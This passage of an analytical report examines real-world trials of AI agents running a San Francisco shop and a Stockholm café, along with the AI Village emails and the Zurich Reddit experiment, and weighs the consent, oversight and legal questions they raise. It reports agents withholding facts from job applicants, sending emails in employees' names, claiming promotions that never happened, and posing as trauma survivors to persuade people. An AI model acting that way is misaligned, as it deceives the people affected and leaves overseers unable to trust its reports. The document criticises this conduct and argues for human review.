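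Missing tools only partly explain the agents' mistakes. Fortune quotes Petersson joking that nobody has found a way to connect software to a coffee maker, but the baristas made the coffee competently without that connection. Mona couldn't see the street, and its mistake was to draw the sketch without asking for help. Its instructions invited it to ask for tools, and anyone on the site could have sent it a photo. Luna does receive photos of the shop floor, but it repeatedly mistakes a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asks a clerk to remove it. Better vision would prevent the error, and a note that the cover is fixed to the floor would at least stop Luna from repeating it.

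Ordinary software could have prevented several of the costliest mistakes without a better model. A reminder two hours before the wholesaler's deadline would probably have prevented most of the emergency orders. A counter in the scheduling system could have flagged the third late arrival, and a check that kept the shop closed until someone was on the rota would have caught the failure to schedule staff for the first day.

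More memory or better tools would not prevent the undisclosed recruitment or the emails in employees' names. In the first case, the agent had the relevant fact and withheld it. In the second, it presumably had not mistaken itself for an employee. A more capable agent could carry out both deceptions more convincingly, so the operator would have to forbid them outright and check the agent's outgoing messages.

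### How far an AI ran these businesses

Bloomberg describes Luna as effectively the shop's chief executive, but in an *IEEE Spectrum* interview quoted by Slashdot, employee Felix Carson describes more or less running the shop while the AI keeps a checklist. Carson sometimes ignores an instruction to check something in the back, because doing so would leave the shop floor unattended, but calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off. An employee told Pirate Wires that they had never had an easier job and called the manager "a damn near non-entity".

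In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day about prices, orders, schedules and other matters, most of them without human input. It says it turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. Someone had asked for logs that separated human decisions from the agent's, and Luna responded in the post with examples. An agent's description of its own work is weak evidence. The AI Village agents, for example, reported promotions that had never happened.

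The label "run by AI" is easier to assess one decision at a time, by asking who noticed the need, who chose the action, who approved it and who carried it out. Luna can do almost everything involved in ordering candles except unpack the box, so the label is a fair description of the buying. In the dismissal, people noticed that Luna had failed to act, prompted it twice, approved its recommendation and told the worker. Andon Labs announced that an AI boss had fired a human employee. It would have been more accurate to say that the AI recommended the firing after reminders, and the company acknowledged that Luna had needed a nudge.

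Some of the agent's involvement is also contrived. The clerk could have sold the SFGate reporter a drink in seconds, but routing the sale through Luna gave the AI a larger role in running the shop and made the service worse.

The company's approval step protects workers only if it limits the agent's control. Andon Labs formally employs all the shop's workers on guaranteed pay, and Stan reports its assurance that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. If the reviewers would really have refused a bad recommendation, the workers have some protection, but the decision to dismiss was partly the reviewers' own. If they approve whatever Luna decides, as the SFGate reporter suggested, the agent is in charge and the workers have very little protection. The number of recommendations that reviewers have refused or changed would help to show which is closer to the truth.

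*Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" and describes the goal as organisations that run without them. Human review was the main safeguard in the dismissal, though.

### Research and publicity

Barmann writes that the shop has "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool" for Andon Labs, and admits that covering the story helps the company. There is evidence for this view. The shop's website advertises its appearance on the front page of *The New York Times*. In September, the company also opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent designed to run any company, built on the platform Andon Labs uses for its own businesses. Publicity for the shop is good advertising for Pion, even if the shop sells little.

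The founders deny that they want a chain of AI-run shops. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), they say they are doing this because they believe that future is coming anyway. Hanna Petersson, of the company's technical team, told the news agency AFP that the company wants to find out what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people, before this becomes normal in the job market. The company gave a similar reason for publishing its account of the dismissal, and it considers dismissal one of the most sensitive parts of the relationship between an AI manager and its staff. It also presents Pion as research, because customers' businesses would allow many more experiments than it could run itself.

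Both motives are probably real, and Barmann accepts that the stunt may foreshadow what happens in ordinary businesses. Andon Labs has published unflattering findings about its agents, such as the forgotten handbook and the eggs ordered for a kitchen without a stove. This counts only slightly in its favour, because such mistakes also make better news stories than competent work does.

Whatever the motive, publicity affects the evidence by bringing in customers who want to see an AI manager. It may also change how employees treat the manager, since they know that their boss is an experiment and that Andon Labs pays them either way. The SFGate reporter's complaint that nobody had set up the experiment to yield proper results is fair about profit, because there is no similar shop with a human manager for comparison and the displayed balance may leave out the two largest bills. The trials are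 more useful as a record of specific mistakes. Andon Labs could improve that record by publishing full monthly accounts and a list of every time a person corrected or prompted the agent.

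## Consent, fairness to outsiders and legal responsibility

Full accounts from the Stockholm café would show what the trial cost Andon Labs. They would not show what it cost the police officer who had to return the agent's sketch of the outdoor seating, which it had drawn without ever seeing the street. In May 2026, the programmer and writer Simon Willison objected to the trial on behalf of people like that officer. Willison found the stories about eggs and napkins amusing, but thought it unethical to run experiments that "steal time from people". The argument has three steps:

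1. The café's suppliers and the officials who handled its permits did not agree to take part in an experiment.
2. The agent's mistakes took up their time.
3. A person working for the operator should therefore approve outgoing actions that affect other people.

### Testing Willison's argument

Nobody asked the suppliers or officials to join an experiment, but the lack of consent is more serious for the officials. Suppliers agreed to do business with cafés, including badly run ones. A wholesaler earns money from each order and can drop a customer who causes too much trouble. The police have to process every application, however poor. They also need the municipality's approval before they allow seating in a public place, so a bad sketch can take up staff time at both offices.

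The second step is true, but only the extra time counts, compared with an ordinary new café, whose owner also makes mistakes. Suppose an officer spends 30 minutes returning a sketch and has to do this for 20% of ordinary applicants. A sketch of a street the agent has never seen is almost certain to be returned, so the trial adds about 0.8 × 30 = 24 minutes to the officer's work. That is a small burden, but someone from Andon Labs could have prevented it by photographing the pavement.

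Businesses inconvenience other people in small ways every day without asking. Nobody expects a restaurant to get its baker's formal consent before phoning to change an order. But the restaurant gains nothing from annoying its baker. If an AI agent muddles an order during a trial, the operator can study and publish the result, and so has a reason to let the confusion continue.

A badly run café tends to close, which limits how long its mistakes affect other people. But an operator who values what a trial teaches can keep the café open, and its suppliers then keep dealing with the mistakes. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has stayed open. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that it has fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that the model often costs as much to run as the café takes in.

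An email takes the same time to read whatever the operator's motive, so it is fairer to judge the operator by whether they could have foreseen the burden and easily prevented it. By that standard, a new café's ordinary questions to the permit office are acceptable, but the invented street is not.

Willison's conclusion is broader than this reasoning supports. Requiring approval for every outgoing action would cover even the daily bread order, which the baker expects, and would overload the approver. The reasoning does support requiring approval for a first message to a stranger, anything sent to a public body, and any request to act urgently or undo an earlier order, such as the café's "EMERGENCY" emails to suppliers. An operator could instead pay suppliers for wasted work, but it can't properly pay a police officer, so it has to prevent mistakes that affect officials.

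### Does approval spoil the test?

Kapoor and colleagues accept human intervention in open-world evaluations and ask evaluators to specify how much they allow. An operator might still object that requiring approval makes a trial less realistic, because the future businesses it is meant to represent will have no approver. But if the log keeps each refused request, as described earlier, the only information the operator loses is how the outsider would have reacted.

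The value of that reaction varies. A colleague who compared the café's sketch with the street would have found that the agent draws places it has never seen. The police's reply added only that they had noticed. In the App Store trial, the researchers wanted to learn what Apple would decide, and nobody could predict that, so a single submission was easier to justify.

Andon Labs has a more fundamental objection. In its Y Combinator profile, the company rejects human oversight as a source of safety. It may be right that people won't be able to supervise autonomous organisations for long. That is a reason to develop automatic checks, but it doesn't entitle an operator to use strangers' time to test them. The operator can instead have the software and a person judge the same drafts before anything goes out.

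### The AI Village thank-you emails

On 25 December 2025, AI Village gave its agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness". The agent running Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's public records to reconstruct how the agent wrote to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go.

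The agent found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change, which reveals the author's email. About six minutes after reporting the address, it had sent him six paragraphs of praise. It checked that its count of sent messages had risen from 58 to 59, then recorded the act of kindness as complete. None of its checks concerned whether Pike would want the email. Pike responded with a public post that included the line "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

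The email disclosed that it came from an AI system. It also warned that the project publishes conversations by default, so Pike would have had to make a special request to reply privately. Some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment, because the sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5". A better notice would name the operator and give the address of a person who can deal with complaints.

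The organisers had already had a warning when, over an earlier two-week period, four Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained errors, but many didn't reach their intended recipients because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

After the complaints, AI Digest's Adam Binksmith said the team had told the agents, in their standing instructions and in a direct message, not to send unsolicited emails. He thought the emails had wasted very little time but accepted that the team should probably have acted sooner. The agents kept their email accounts because they needed them for other tasks, such as running a shop. According to the project's summary, quoted by the technology site It's FOSS, the agents then built a prototype of a platform that people could choose to join.

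Binksmith also defended the experiment's purpose, arguing that it is "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals (Hawking, *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*). It probably is, but AI Digest could have given the agents a list of people who had agreed to receive acts of kindness. The agents would still have had to choose a person and decide what to do.

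A new instruction is also a weak safeguard. Willison first thought the team should disable the accounts, then realised that an agent with a browser could open a free one elsewhere. An operator can hold outgoing mail for approval and block the main webmail sites, but still needs the instruction because agents can reach people through contact forms.

Binksmith's estimate of the harm counted only lost time. Pike could have read the email in a minute, and most of the anger was about getting a machine-written thank-you at all. Paying people for their time would not address that complaint.

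### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI-written comments could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, their bots posted more than a thousand comments. Some of the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

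The forum banned AI-generated comments, and neither its moderators nor Reddit knew about the experiment. The researchers eventually emailed the moderators to apologise for breaking the rule. But they argued that the topic's importance made it "crucial to conduct a study of this kind", according to eWEEK's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*.

The university's ethics committee had seen the plan beforehand. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding. Swiss law requires ethics approval for research on disease and the human body, but not for experiments that involve arguing with people online. The researchers did not follow the recommendations, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit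 study leader gets warning* (2025).

Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the university at first stood by its approval of the study. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review. Reddit banned the accounts and made formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish their results, so the forum's members had borne the burden of the experiment without anyone gaining its findings.

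The Zurich readers had a stronger claim to be asked for consent than the café's suppliers, because the researchers were studying the readers themselves. The deception was also part of the design. A reader might change their mind because they trusted a survivor's account of an assault that never happened.

Human approval would not have protected the outsiders. The researchers told the moderators that they had checked every comment by hand before posting it. The researchers were checking for harmful content, but the comments were meant to deceive, so approving one meant approving the deception. An approver protects outsiders only if told to consider their interests.

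The argument from realism is stronger here than it was for the café, since people who know they may be arguing with software could respond differently. Researchers could still recruit volunteers, tell them that some comments might come from AI, and reveal afterwards which ones did. The results would be less natural, but the importance of the question doesn't explain why this forum's members had to take part without being asked. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the experiment plainly unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, which argues for open experiments of public value.

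### What the operator owes each group

Employees and guests in a home need different notice and remedies, because an employee depends on the operator for income and a guest may not know an agent is there. The table lists a suggested minimum for each group.

| Group | What to tell them, and when | Main protection | Appeal or compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants and employees | Before the first interview, that an AI will interview or manage them | Written pay and hours; a person decides on hiring and dismissal | Review by someone outside the trial team; payment of lost wages |
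| Customers | Before they order or pay | A human clerk who can sell and refund | A prompt refund |
| Suppliers | In the first message, with a person's name and number | Limits on orders and cancellations | Payment for wasted work |
| Public officials | In the application | A person checks the facts and signs | Immediate correction by that person |
| Household members | Before installation, each adult separately | Manual control of every device; no publication of their data without consent | Removal of the agent, deletion of data, payment for damage |
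| Guests | On arrival or before | Cameras and microphones off; doors that open by hand | The same, without having to go through the host |

Applicants have the strongest claim to be told early that they are dealing with an AI, because they are deciding whether to work for it. Luna avoided telling them early so as not to put off good candidates. Good Morning America reports that the founders only observed the hiring, and that Luna offered some people a job after about three minutes. An applicant whom Luna wrongly rejected had no one to appeal to, and might not have known that software had made the decision.

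Customers need a person with the authority to help them. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) describes how two members of a digital psychiatry team tried to buy mugs at the shop while Luna was offline and the clerk had no authority to take payment. The pair spent about two weeks exchanging emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

Employees also need protection for their time and privacy. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the café's agent often messaged baristas outside working hours, which is frowned on in Swedish workplaces. Ordinary software could hold these messages until the next shift.

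Protecting privacy is harder when the trial produces a public story. Andon Labs published a detailed account of the employee's lateness and dismissal. Pirate Wires reports that Luna had hired only three employees before then, so acquaintances could probably identify the person even without a name. An operator should ask for permission to publish disciplinary records when it hires someone, because a person who has just lost a job has little reason to agree.

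In a home, the person who installs the agent can't consent for everyone else. A parent can agree for a baby, but not for a partner whose sleeping hours appear in the log. A babysitter who learns about the cameras only on arrival may feel unable to refuse without losing the evening's pay. The operator should tell the babysitter about them before the babysitter accepts the job, or pause the agent during the visit.

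### What Andon Labs' employment assurance covers

Andon Labs promises the shop's workers formal employment, guaranteed pay, fair wages and full legal protections. Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* describes the same arrangement for the café. This arrangement is valuable because it identifies a company that owes the wages. In California, an employer must also carry insurance that covers injuries at work, whoever was at fault.

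"Full legal protections" means much less when it comes to dismissal, at least in San Francisco. California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is lawful. Swedish employers need objective grounds after a probationary period of up to six months, so the same promise protects a barista in Stockholm much better than a shop clerk in San Francisco.

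"Guaranteed pay" also does not specify how many hours are covered or whether any pay continues after dismissal, and it does not ensure equal pay. Barmann links to an April report; according to its headline, the shop's agent was paying female employees less. A difference in experience might justify a pay gap, but someone at the company should compare the wages before the agent offers them.

Lichtenberg notes that Andon Labs added "For now" to its statement that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The review of Luna's recommendation supports the statement for employees, but rejected applicants got no such review, even though a job was at stake. According to The Next Web, Lukas Petersson said that the company would step in over an illegal or unethical decision. This might not cover a decision that is lawful but careless.

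Petersson also says that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. The inspection is some evidence that working conditions there were lawful, but it doesn't show how the agent treats suppliers or applicants. Overall, the assurance protects wages fairly well, offers San Francisco staff little protection against dismissal, and does nothing for people the agent turns away.

### When US human-subjects rules reach a private company

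The main US regulation on research with people is the Common Rule, in Part 46 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers research that a participating federal department or agency conducts or supports, so it usually doesn't apply to a company that pays for its own trial. The company may come under the rule if it accepts federal research money or works with a university that applies the rule to all its studies.

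The Food and Drug Administration's own requirements for clinical investigations of drugs and medical devices apply even when a company pays for everything. Some states also have their own laws. Maryland, for example, requires anyone who conducts research on people to follow the federal protections.

Even where the Common Rule applies, it may not protect the people Willison had in mind. Its definition of research, a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, could cover many live trials. But it defines a human subject as a living person *about whom* the researcher obtains information, either by interacting with them or from identifiable private records. Baristas are therefore subjects if the operator studies how they respond to an AI manager, but a wholesaler's clerk is probably not a subject if the operator records only how an agent handles a late delivery.

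A review board can also waive consent, but only if the risk is minimal, the research could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must inform the subjects afterwards. "Minimal" means no greater than the risks of daily life, so a confusing order for napkins would pass easily, but an AI's decision to fire someone would not. An operator the rule doesn't cover can still ask someone independent to apply the same test.

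### Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has specific rules for testing in the world, but they cover only certain systems. Article 60 concerns high-risk AI that a provider wants to test outside a laboratory before putting it on the market or into service. The main conditions are:

- The provider submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which must approve it. Silence for 30 days counts as approval unless national law rules this out.
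- The test lasts no longer than necessary, up to six months, with one possible extension of six more.
- Qualified people oversee it, and they can reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- Participants give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. They can also have their personal data deleted.
- The provider reports serious incidents and is liable under the ordinary rules for damage caused during the test.

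Article 61 requires that participants learn the test's purpose, duration and possible inconvenience beforehand, as well as their right to refuse or leave, how to ask for a decision to be reversed, and whom to contact. The provider must date and document the consent and give the participant a copy. Law enforcement tests have a limited exception to the consent requirement.

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include screening job applicants, evaluating workers and making decisions about dismissal, but not ordering eggs or applying for outdoor seating. The café's agent could therefore be high-risk when it recruits staff but not when it orders supplies, and Article 61 would not require the police officer's consent. The articles may not apply to the recruitment either, because an agent that hires staff for a working café may already be in service rather than being tested.

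Articles 60 and 61 appear to apply from 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled, even though the EU amended the Act this year. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July. The regulation postponed the obligations for Annex III systems, including those used in employment, to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* describes the new dates as applying to Chapter III, and Articles 60 and 61 are in Chapter VI.

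Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also affects real-world testing. The original Article 60 covered only Annex III systems, and CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes a proposal to extend such testing to AI in regulated products. An operator testing AI in a medical device or a machine should therefore check the amended article rather than rely on the 2024 text.

The postponement weakens the consent rules in practice. Article 60 lets a provider test a high-risk system before it meets the full requirements. Until those requirements apply, an operator can just start using a hiring agent, so it has little reason to submit a testing plan.

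Two other EU rules already matter more for the café. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to face significant decisions made solely by software, and its introduction gives recruitment without human involvement as an example. Lichtenberg reports that the café's agent screened, interviewed and made offers to baristas by itself, so a rejected applicant might have a case. GDPR has exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can usually ask a human to reconsider.

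The table gives the likely position for five trials.

| Trial | Common Rule | Articles 60 and 61 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco shop | Not without federal support or a similar link | No, because it runs in the US |
| App Store trial | Depends on funding and university policy; Apple's reviewers were probably not subjects | No, because app publishing is not a high-risk use |
| Café's orders and permits | Not without a US link | No, because these are not high-risk uses |
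| Café's recruitment | Not without a US link | Possible for a test now, but the first hiring came before August 2026 |
| Zurich experiment | Not without a US link | No, because it ended before they applied |

### Contracts, hiring and injuries

An agent is not a legal person in the United States or the EU, so it can't owe money or defend a lawsuit. Legal claims over its actions go to the people and companies behind it.

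Contracts are the simplest case. Nearly every US state, including California, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. If an operator gives an agent a company card and the agent orders too many candles, the operator will normally have to pay for them. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

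Not every promise an agent makes is binding. A customer who gets an agent to offer a $1 Cybertruck almost certainly knows the price is a mistake, so a court probably wouldn't enforce the sale. A barista whose name the agent put on an email without permission isn't normally bound by it either, but may have to spend time proving they didn't write it.

An employer can't avoid discrimination law by letting software make hiring decisions. California made this explicit in employment regulations that took effect in October 2025, which also require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The supplier of the software may be liable too. In July 2024, a federal judge allowed job applicants to pursue a claim that the software company Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that rejected them. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. If the ruling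 stands, a company that sells AI managers to other businesses could face claims from people who applied for jobs at those businesses.

Injuries can involve more parties. Emrah Karakaya, a professor at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked Brooks who would be to blame if a café customer got food poisoning. EU food law makes the business that runs the café responsible for the food it serves, whether a person or an AI agent ordered the ingredients. The business might then have a claim against its supplier. If the agent had bought unsafe equipment or given dangerous cleaning instructions, the company would still be the obvious first defendant.

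A California law in force since January 2026 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the other parts of the case, such as that the defendant was negligent and that this caused the injury. New EU product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product and let an injured person claim for a defect without proving negligence. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

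How an operator and a model developer should share the cost of an agent's error is less clear. The split may depend on their contract, what caused the error and who controlled the scaffold. An operator should settle it before the trial and check that its insurance covers the agent's actions. Otherwise, someone with a small loss could spend more on finding the right defendant than they could recover.

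### A review form for outgoing actions

An operator can fill in this form before allowing a new kind of outgoing action. The answers are for the café's outdoor seating permit, as things stood before the first submission. The police's online service accepted applications without BankID, the electronic ID most Swedes use, so the café could not rely on the service to check that a person was behind the application.

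| Question | Answer for the café's permit |
|---|---|
| What will the agent send, and to whom? | An application and a sketch of the pavement, to the Stockholm police |
| What should the trial find out? | Whether the agent can obtain a permit |
| Whom could a mistake affect? | Police and municipal staff; pedestrians and wheelchair users, if the tables block the way |
| Have they agreed, and can they refuse? | No, and the police must process the application |
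| What fact does the agent lack? | What the street looks like |
| Can a less risky test answer part of the question? | Yes, a colleague can compare the sketch with the street |
| Who approves it, and on what evidence? | A named employee, using photos and measurements |
| What will the recipient know? | That an AI drafted the application, and how to reach the employee who checked it |
| Which legal duties apply? | Permit rules, accurate information and data protection; probably not the Common Rule or Article 61 |
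| Who will correct a mistake, and how? | The same employee, by phoning the police and sending a corrected sketch |
| When does the agent have to stop? | After one returned application, when a person takes over |
| Decision | Hold the sketch, log it as a failed attempt, and submit only a version that matches the street |
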